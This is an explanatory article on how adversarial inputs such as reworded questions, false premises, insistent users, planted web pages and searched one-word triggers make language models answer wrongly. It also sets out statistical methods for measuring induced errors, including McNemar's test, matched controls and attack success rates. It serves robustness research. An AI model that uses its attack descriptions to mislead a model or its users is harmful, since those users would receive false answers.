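# How adversarial inputs affect the accuracy and reliability of language model answers

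## Adversarial inputs and the measures of a good answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model's output depends on its input, so anyone who can choose or alter that input has some influence over whether the answer is right. The problem is older than chatbots. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first demonstrations of attacks on spam filters to 2004, and work on image classifiers and on systems that read text came later.

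Take the question of which city is the capital of Australia. It can reach a model in at least five forms.

| Form | What the model reads | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| Reworded | Which city is the seat of Australia's national government? | Canberra |
| False premise | In what year did Sydney become the capital of Australia? | It never did; the capital is Canberra |
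| Pushback | The clean question, the model's correct answer, then a reply in which the user insists on Sydney | Canberra, again |
| Corrupted document | The clean question, plus a web page that someone has edited to name Sydney as the capital | Canberra, ideally with a warning about the page |

An induced error is one that the model would not have made on the clean input. If a model answers the clean question correctly but says Sydney once the edited page is part of its input, the answer has flipped and the error is induced. Saying Sydney in response to the clean question is an ordinary error. Capitals make a convenient example because models seldom get them wrong unaided, since training text repeats them constantly, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. With most questions, the two kinds of error are harder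 to tell apart.

### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is text that someone has chosen or altered in order to make a model answer wrongly or unreliably. This follows the definition of "adversarial examples" that Goodfellow, who coined the phrase, prefers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He adds that the change need not be small, that the standard is correct behavior rather than human perception, and that the attacker may fail. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and therefore useless as a measure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) also emphasizes that an adversary supplied the input, which need not be special in itself. NIST uses a narrower definition, in which adversarial examples are altered samples that stay similar to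 an original. That definition fits a reworded question well but fits pressure from an insistent user poorly.

An attacker can use a program to choose the words. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a search program that started with filler words and repeatedly replaced them with words that pushed the model further toward a chosen wrong output. One target was a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. On pairs where it did follow, the model was right 89.49% of the time. Adding the single word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence reduced accuracy to 0.03%. "Nobody" may change what the sentence means, but "championship", which negates nothing, reduced accuracy to 0.83%. The figures come from small models of the 2010s and are out of date, but the words are still instructive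 because nothing about them reveals an attack.

Ordinary users could also have written much of the adversarial text that researchers feed to chatbots. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) prints clean and adversarial versions of a film review that differ only in that the adversarial one has "jovial" in place of "happy", a word an ordinary reviewer could have chosen. A typing slip can match a misspelling that an attack program selected, and a user who misremembers Sydney as the capital of Australia can type the same sentence as a user who wants to mislead the model. When the text and settings are the same, the model is equally likely to err, whatever the writer's intent.

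The distinction between attacks and honest mistakes still matters, partly because of frequency. An attacker looks for the inputs that do the most damage, while slips and false memories aren't chosen for their effect, so an error rate from a search is closer to a worst case than to what ordinary users encounter. Attackers can also adapt to a model, which people making honest mistakes don't do. Gilmer and colleagues observe that if the attacker has to move first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them, but an attacker who adjusts to the finished model offers no fixed pattern to learn. An experiment in which researchers write hundreds of false premises does measure the effect of such sentences, whoever writes them, but it cannot measure how often people write them.

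### What an attacker controls and sees

An attacker may control the question, the conversation around it, or the documents that the model reads. NIST distinguishes "query access", where the attacker submits text to the model, from "resource control", where the attacker modifies web pages or files that the model will read when answering someone else. Attackers can also tamper with training data or the model itself, which is a different subject. A person who rewords their own question to get a wrong answer mostly misleads themselves, unless the answer is passed to a third party, while a person who edits a web page can mislead strangers. In experiments on questions and conversations, the researcher usually plays the attacker, so it is fair to ask which real situation the experiment represents.

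A reader may also fairly ask what limits the attacker is under. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of limits. The strictest allows only changes that no human could detect. Looser ones allow changes that preserve the content, or any input that looks unsuspicious, and at the far end there are no limits at all. Their example of a content-preserving attack is a pirate who streams a boxing match and crops the picture to get past an automated copyright filter. The cropping is obvious, but the viewers don't mind. The natural limit on a reworded question is that the right answer stays the same, and the limit on a planted document is probably that a casual reader would not find the page odd.

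Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack on the capital question succeeds with any answer except Canberra, while a targeted one might succeed only with Sydney. The same set of answers can therefore give different attack success rates (the share of attacked items on which the attack had its intended effect).

NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the model's internals, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. Black-box access also varies, since some services return only the answer and others also return the probabilities behind it. Keeping the internals secret gives limited protection, because an attack built on one model can work on another. Wallace and colleagues built their one-word triggers using the internals of two models, then tested them on a third that was not used in the search.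 On pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, the triggers lowered the third model's accuracy by about 90 percentage points on average, slightly more than they did for the first two.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

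$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

A decoding method then chooses a token using the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always answers Canberra. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it answers Sydney about three times in ten. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly. At T = 0.5 the three cities get about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they get about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

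When a model samples its answers, the same input can produce different ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in May 2025, telling it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. If they had added a misleading sentence before the second attempt, they might have attributed the new date to it. Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but it is probably not the setting most chatbot users encounter.

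Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and doing so can correct errors. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, while the related model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its trace and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues think tokens are part of the problem, since the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters. But because the final answer depends on the trace, a falsehood in the trace can carry through to the answer.

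In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches documents for the question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. In many studies, this reduces ordinary error. But whoever writes the documents then supplies part of the input, and NIST points out that models receive data and instructions through the same channel, with no separate channel for less trusted text.

A program can easily mark multiple-choice answers, but free-form answers can be worded in too many ways for this, so researchers often have a second model compare them with a reference answer. Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct. A reported change in accuracy of one or two percentage points may therefore be partly due to grading errors.

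### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The usual scoring treats declining to answer the same as answering wrongly, so accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model does each. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and reported both accuracy and a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Accuracy minus the net score gives the share of wrong answers, and the remaining share is questions the model did not answer. They then added an agreement check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined if they were not.

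| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions and had an accuracy of 37%. If an adversarial input turned all of those refusals into confident false answers, its accuracy would still be 37%, so accuracy alone would not show the harm.

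Consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to equivalent inputs, meaning inputs that have the same right answer and add no relevant evidence. One way to compute it is as the share of all pairs of answers that agree. If a model answers five wordings of the capital question with Canberra four times and Sydney once, six of the ten pairs agree and consistency is 0.6. Another measure is the share of answers that match the most common one, which is 0.8 here, so a paper needs to state which formula it uses. Re-running a single wording is also a different test from comparing several wordings, because it detects only the randomness of sampling. A model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In the table, the agreement check removed only between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers.

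Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. For a language model, the confidence figure may come from token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or verbal confidence, which is a number the model states in its answer. These figures can differ.

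The commonest summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort n answers into M bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and accuracy, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets three right in each bin. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the 90% bin and 0 in the 60% bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

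The Brier score works answer by answer. With confidence p and outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For the same ten answers, the 90% group contributes 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.65, and the 60% group contributes 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.20. The sum is 2.85, and dividing it by ten gives a score of 0.285. Lower is better for both measures.

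A model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave 60% confidence to all ten answers, its ECE would be zero because six of the ten are right, but its confidence would not help identify the four wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, whereas a model that gave 100% to the right answers and 0% to the wrong ones would score zero. If an attack makes two of the right answers in the 90% group in the earlier example wrong and leaves the stated confidence unchanged, ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.35 and the Brier score from 0.285 to 0.445. An attack that lowers accuracy can therefore worsen an overconfident model's calibration without changing its stated confidence.

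### Why models err without an attacker

Kalai and colleagues (2025) give a statistical account of ordinary errors, in particular hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods. They first argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match the probabilities of a huge body of text, produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true.

The argument compares writing valid statements with the easier-looking job of recognizing them. Any model can act as a recognizer: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise reject it. Test this recognizer on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half random errors. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the recognizer's rate of mistakes, then

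$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's total probability above the threshold departs from that of the training text, a weak form of miscalibration. The recognizer can slip by accepting a falsehood. In that case the model itself produces the falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its share of the test mixture. It can also slip by rejecting a truth. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does, and the true statements there can absorb very little of it, so most of it lands on falsehoods.

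Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, no pattern connects names to dates, and a recognizer can do little to judge a date that the training text never mentioned. A method based on an idea of Alan Turing's estimates the share of facts still unseen as the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

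Models also make errors for other reasons. They repeat falsehoods from their training text, and they miscount letters because of how they represent words. Some questions differ from anything common in training, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, an example from Kalai and colleagues. An unusual wording can therefore cause a mistake even when the user doesn't intend one.

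Later training should teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. This half of their account is less secure than the first. The inequality applies to calibrated models, and although pretrained models tend to be calibrated, finished chatbots often are not. The claim that test scores drive guessing in finished chatbots is a reasonable explanation, but it has not been proven. Kalai and colleagues also do not regard hallucination as inevitable, because a system with a fixed list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't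 know" to everything else.

If the account is roughly right, ordinary errors are concentrated in questions about rare facts, where a model's answer is little better than a random guess among plausible options. An attack on such a question may only replace one guess with another. Re-elicitation, which means asking the same question again in other words or settings, can recover a correct answer that a false premise or a pushy user has displaced, but not a fact, such as a person's birthday, that the training text never contained.

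## How experiments separate an attack's effect from ordinary error

If a model answers 90% of clean questions correctly and 84% of attacked ones, the attack may not have caused the full six-point difference. The attacked questions may have been harder to begin with, or sampling may have produced a few more wrong answers than usual. Researchers remove differences in difficulty with a paired design, in which they give the model every question once clean and once attacked and compare the answers.

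In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 900 of 1,000 clean questions correctly. Under attack, 90 answers change from right to wrong and 30 change from wrong to right.

| | Right under attack | Wrong under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Wrong when clean | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 84% because, out of 1,000 answers, 90 change from right to wrong and 30 change from wrong to right. The attacker didn't intend the 30 corrections. They can happen because a model sometimes favors one answer over another so slightly that almost any change to the input can switch its answer, whether to a wrong one or a right one.

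### McNemar's test

The 880 answers that stayed right or stayed wrong don't contribute to the drop, so we need to know only whether a split of 90 to 30 is more lopsided than chance would produce. The statistician McNemar published a test for this in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models to check whether compressed versions of a model had lost accuracy. An attack experiment has the same structure, but it compares two versions of the input instead of two versions of the model.

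Suppose the attack helps as often as it hurts. Then each of the 120 flips is like a coin toss, and about 60 should go each way. With b for the number of losses and c for the number of gains, McNemar's statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-30)^2}{90+30} = 30$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance, about 5% of the time, and a value of 30 or more less than once in ten million experiments. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does, which gives 29.0 here. The formula is an approximation that typically needs at least 25 flips, according to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025). With fewer, researchers can compute the coin-toss probability exactly, as Kübler and colleagues do whatever the number of flips.

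Pairing matters most when effects are small. Suppose a weaker attack caused 30 losses and 15 gains, a drop of 1.5 points. If the researcher treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) would be about 1.4 points, and the drop would look like noise. Pairing the answers reduces the standard error to about 0.7 points and gives a McNemar's statistic of 5.0, which passes the threshold. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) also argues for analyzing differences question by question.

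Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces random error further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the particular sample of questions. Averaging reduces only prediction noise, but this was the larger of the two in most of the comparisons Wang examined. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Using both pairing and averaging lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

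McNemar's test detects only a change in accuracy. If an attack on 1,000 questions made 200 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right, the statistic would be zero even though 40% of the answers had flipped. Kübler and colleagues found a milder case when they compared two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with the original. The versions flipped nearly equal shares of answers, 8.71% and 9.03%, but accuracy rose by 0.04 points in one and fell by 0.79 in the other. A significant result can also be a gain in accuracy. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports such a gain, of 1.8 points, when a harmless change was made to the question given to a Qwen model grading breast density. Reporting the number of flips in each direction, as that paper does, lets readers judge accuracy and consistency separately.

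### Re-runs and matched controls

A significant McNemar result shows that the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would plausibly produce. It doesn't show which feature of the attacked input was responsible, or how many of the 90 losses would have happened without the attack. Researchers need to test the same questions under further conditions to find out.

The easiest way to measure ordinary error is to run the clean questions again. Even with greedy decoding, where the output should in theory never vary, Kübler and colleagues found that repeating the same command on about 25,000 questions changed the score of 1.31% of the answers. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to as much as 2.76%. The answers vary because computers round the model's intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The variation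 is larger for models that write reasoning traces, and the same paper cites an earlier finding of accuracy differences of up to 9%.

Newer models also vary between runs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second. Although the totals were nearly equal, the verdict changed on seven items. If someone had added a misleading sentence before the second run, a careless reader of the results could have blamed it for all seven changes.

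Researchers can measure this background variation and subtract it. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) does so for retrieval-augmented generation. When a system answered the same question repeatedly from the same documents, 89% of answer pairs agreed in meaning. When the two answers came from different versions of the document collection, 79% agreed, so changing the documents added about ten points of disagreement. On a subset of 100 questions, the change added about nine points of disagreement for one model without affecting its accuracy. A good baseline requires many runs. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) used 6,000 repeats of unchanged prompts as a baseline for measuring how rewording affects product recommendations by GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

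Re-running a prompt does not test the effect of changing its text, though, and any change may flip the answer. A matched control is a harmless change of the same kind and size as the adversarial one. *Compared to What?* (2026) likens it to a placebo and describes making one by measuring the share of tokens that the change under study alters, then having a language model paraphrase the original while altering a similar share. A simpler alternative in the paper is to put a fixed, off-topic sentence before the prompt. That sentence may not be harmless on every task, since adding irrelevant sentences is itself a way to attack mathematics problems. For the edited web page that names Sydney as Australia's capital, a sensible control would be the same page with an equally small edit to some other detail.

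*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a clear result, although it measures the amount of reasoning rather than accuracy. Instructions to consider multiple approaches increased the models' reasoning to between 3.0 and 6.7 times the baseline, depending on the wording. Control instructions of the same length left it at 0.96 to 1.05 times, so length alone cannot explain the increase.

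The invented experiment could continue as follows.

| Second condition | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Accuracy | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions, re-run | 25 | 25 | 90% | 0 |
| Matched control | 40 | 30 | 89% | 1.4 |
| Attack | 90 | 30 | 84% | 30 |

An attack's effect can be statistically significant when the control's is not, even if the two conditions differ little, so the better test pairs the attacked answers with the control answers. Suppose 80 questions are answered correctly under the control and incorrectly under the attack, and 30 are the reverse. McNemar's statistic is then 22.7, and the adversarial content itself accounts for five points of the six-point drop.

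By the same reasoning, about 50 of the 90 losses are induced errors that a harmless edit would not have caused. The subtraction gives only a number for the whole set, so identifying those 50 answers requires separate tests on each answer.

### What an attack success rate counts

Attack success rate is the most quoted figure in this literature, but researchers can calculate it in several ways from the same 1,000 answers. The attack turned 90 of the 900 right answers wrong, a rate of 10%. Dividing those 90 by all 1,000 questions gives 9%. Counting every wrong answer under attack, including the 70 that were already wrong, gives 16%. If the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer and got it in 45 of the 90 cases, the targeted rate over the initially right answers would be 5%.

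The choice can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a weaker model answers 500 of 1,000 clean questions correctly, then loses 50 of those under attack and gains none. Its rate is 10% of initially right answers, the same as the stronger model's. Over all questions its rate is 5%, which makes the weaker model look more robust. If every wrong answer counts, its rate is 55%. Kübler and colleagues found that the choice of questions also matters in real data. One compressed model flipped 20.55% of the answers on a set of 12,032 questions, but 31.09% after they cut the set to 6,807 questions that were more likely to flip.

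The error rate among initially right answers comes closest to measuring the errors an attack induces. But the right answers from a single clean run include some lucky guesses, which can turn wrong on a second run even without an attack. In the invented experiment, 25 of the 900 initially right answers turn wrong on a plain re-run (2.8%), and 40 turn wrong under the matched control (4.4%). The attack's 10% rate should therefore be reported with one of those figures, computed over the same 900 questions.

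### Repeated tries, averages and worst cases

Attackers often try several variants of an input, and researchers imitate them. A common rule counts a question as broken if any one of, say, ten rewordings draws a wrong answer. This rule inflates the result even if the rewordings have no effect. If a model misses a question in 5% of runs, then in ten independent tries it misses at least once with probability

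$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A researcher who sent the clean question ten times and called each copy a variant would report a 40% attack success rate for an attack that does nothing.

With a 5% average error rate, ten tries would produce errors on at most about 40% of questions, and only if the model is equally likely to miss every question. If it always misses one question in twenty and never misses the others, ten tries still produce errors on only 5% of questions. Real sets of questions lie in between, so researchers have to measure how much repeated tries raise the error rate. A fair comparison gives the control as many tries as the attack and judges both by the same rule. If the attacker could see each answer and stop at the first success, the control run should stop in the same way. Researchers can also pick the most damaging variant on one batch of questions and then measure its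 effect on a fresh batch.

Testing many hypotheses causes a similar problem. If a paper runs 40 independent significance tests at the 5% level and no real effect exists, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will come out significant. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, which reports 40 tests, uses a standard remedy called Holm's adjustment, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the next smallest by 39 and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. Ten versions of each of 100 questions still give only 100 independent questions, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) computes its uncertainty by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. The same paper cites an estimate that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

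Once researchers have several variants, they can report an average or a worst case. Average-case accuracy is the mean over the variants, and it estimates the accuracy a user with an ordinary wording should expect. Worst-case accuracy is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve. Researchers can compute it by taking the single worst wording for the entire set, as if the attacker had to commit to it in advance, or by taking the worst wording for each question separately. The second method always gives an equal or lower figure, and it assumes an attacker who can try many wordings on every question and recognize the one that worked. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), summarizing earlier work on prompts with the same meaning, notes that the worst ones are often unpredictable.

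### Why weakly held answers flip

Re-runs, paraphrases and attacks all flip some answers, and a simple account explains why. Suppose a model chooses between a right answer and its strongest wrong competitor by greedy decoding. Define the margin as the gap between their log probabilities:

$$m = \log p(\text{right}) - \log p(\text{wrong})$$

The model answers correctly while the margin m is above zero. A change to the input shifts m by Δm, and the answer becomes wrong if m + Δm falls below zero. With only two possible answers, a margin of 0.2 gives the right one a probability of 55%, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. A shift of −0.5 flips the first answer but not the second. Small harmless changes shift margins in both directions, so they also correct some wrong answers whose margins are near zero. If the model samples its answers, the same shift changes the probability of a right answer, with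 no sharp switch at zero.

This account fits earlier work, cited by Kübler and colleagues, which found that answers to classification questions are likely to flip when the top two options have similar probabilities. Kübler and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times with a little sampling noise on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, and nearly half of the questions never changed between right and wrong. After they discarded stable questions like these, the remaining 57% contained 86% of the flips caused by one form of compression, so most of those flips occurred on questions that were already unstable under random noise. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* also cites a finding that models are more stable across prompts when their decoding confidence is high.

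A determined attacker can still overturn answers with wide margins. A harmless paraphrase isn't chosen for its effect on the margin, while an attacker searches for a large shift in one direction. The one-word triggers that Wallace and colleagues found must have overturned some answers with wide margins, since hardly any right answers stayed right when the triggers were added.

Why should two prompts with the same meaning shift the log probabilities at all? Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach this with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let y be the next token, usually the letter of the correct option. To first order,

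$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient on the right measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the change is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the two states:

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

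If a model drew prompts with the same meaning together, the distance between their states and the bound would both shrink toward zero. Liu and Chu observed this clustering in most stages of an image classifier, but found the reverse in the language models. In Llama-3.2 3B, the distance grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, and the bound rose even though the gradient shrank. In most of their comparisons, typing errors pushed the states furthest apart, followed by formatting changes and then paraphrases. Typing errors probably had the largest effect because they break words into unfamiliar tokens.

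They also intervened partway through a run on one prompt, replacing its hidden state with the state from the other prompt and letting the run continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on a set of science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the intervention. It fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters.

This analysis only partly supports the margin account. An upper bound limits how much the output can change, but even when the bound is high, the output may not change at all. The straight-line approximation is reliable for small distances, and 70 is not obviously small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. More importantly, they measure the log probability of a single token, not the gap between right and wrong answers. If a new template lowers the log probability of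 every option by 0.5, the margin stays the same and no answer flips. They found that right and wrong options shift by similar amounts on average, but this does not show whether the options move together. The intervention is suggestive, but copying one run's state into another leaves fewer layers in which the two can diverge, so some reduction was likely anyway. All eleven models had at most four billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading chatbots of 2026 have.

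### Changed questions and rejected answers

An edit that changes the correct answer can produce a flip that has nothing to do with the model's reliability. If someone replaces "capital" with "largest city" in "What is the capital of Australia?", Sydney becomes the right answer, but a scoring program that still expects Canberra will mark that answer as a successful attack. *NumPert* (2025), which tests how models check claims that contain numbers, reports edits that turn a true claim false separately from edits that leave its truth unchanged.

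The mistake can also lie in the template, the fixed text around each question. For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) removed templates that no reader could have answered as intended. With one, the model had to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the expected answer was "other location", a category label that wasn't in the prompt. Others changed the task. Such templates lower every model's worst-case score and make models look more sensitive to wording than they are.

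The other fault is scoring that rejects correct answers. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, when the same system answered the same question from the same documents, 89% of the pairs of answers matched in meaning but only 25% matched word for word. A strict marker would treat most of these harmless differences as inconsistency. If a marker rejects correct answers equally often in both conditions, measured accuracy is too low in both, but the gap between them is only slightly distorted. But if an input changes the style of the answers, for instance by making the model explain itself at length, the marker rejects more correct answers in that condition only, and the difference looks like an effect on accuracy.

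### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers dispute how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. Sclar and colleagues (2024, cited by Sadrieh) found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared instructions with the same meaning and found that Llama-2-70B-chat's score ranged from 0.094 to 0.549. That score measures response quality against a reference model, with 0.5 meaning equal quality, so it is not a share of correct answers. Both of these early results concern models that are now outdated.

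In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the effect was due to the scoring. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The questions came from six benchmarks, three with multiple-choice science questions and three with free-form answers covering stories, mathematics and short facts. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of asking for an answer. All models used greedy decoding.

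The researchers then scored the answers in two ways. The first used rigid methods that followed common practice. For multiple-choice questions, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, and for free-form responses, it extracted the answer and matched it against a reference. The second used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

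On ARC-Challenge, one of the science sets, Gemma-2's rigid score ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged about 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores. This must be a mistake, since twelve values spanning 0.17 would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035.) Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini gave almost the same results.

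Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. People then graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1-mini answered the rest.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Same models, judge | All seven models, judge | Questions marked the same under all 12 templates |
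|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | n/a | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | n/a | n/a | 0.81 | 88% |

The paper's text gives the rigid figure for NarrativeQA as 0.40, but the judge's rankings are more stable whichever figure is used. On MATH, however, the judge made almost no difference, and the rigid marker there could already recognize equivalent mathematical expressions. This suggests that the problem is bad matching rather than automatic marking itself.

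There is strong evidence that poor scoring exaggerated the effect of templates on average accuracy, but weaker evidence for the broader claim that wording has little influence on whether an answer is correct. Part of the rise in rank correlation comes from adding three commercial models, which probably score far above the small open ones and so make the ranking easier to reproduce. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation among the original four models was only 0.50.

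Human graders gave the same verdict under all 12 templates on 73% of the questions across the six benchmarks, which Hua and colleagues present as a sign of stability. For the other 27%, the answer was right under at least one template and wrong under at least one other. Choosing the worst of the 12 wordings for every question would therefore give an accuracy 27 points lower than choosing the best, and on GPQA Diamond the gap would be 48 points. Average accuracy barely changes between templates because the flips in the two directions nearly cancel. Some of these flips would also appear in 12 re-runs of a single template.

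Sadrieh reached a similar conclusion with different data. For four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, he measured the gap between the best and worst template, first for each question and then for a dataset as a whole. The dataset gap was 54% smaller on average, because a template that failed on one question often succeeded on another. He also disagrees with Hua and colleagues about the direction of the scoring error. He argues that comparing the probabilities of listed options can hide sensitivity, because the right option may stay slightly ahead while the answer the model would actually write changes. Both errors seem possible, since a template that doesn't fit the scoring method makes the model look unstable, while one that fits it perfectly leaves out whatever could go wrong in a written answer. Using a judge doesn't guarantee reliable scores either. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization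 for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) cites an earlier finding that judge-based evaluations are especially vulnerable to prompt changes on complex reasoning tasks.

Newer models still lose some accuracy when the wording changes, though far less than 76 points. For Claude Opus 4.5, *Brittlebench* (2026) found average drops of 0.4 to 6.5 points on six multiple-choice benchmarks, depending on the category of change. Typing errors can cause larger drops. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard slips lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode by an average of about 15 points in tests with 100 questions.

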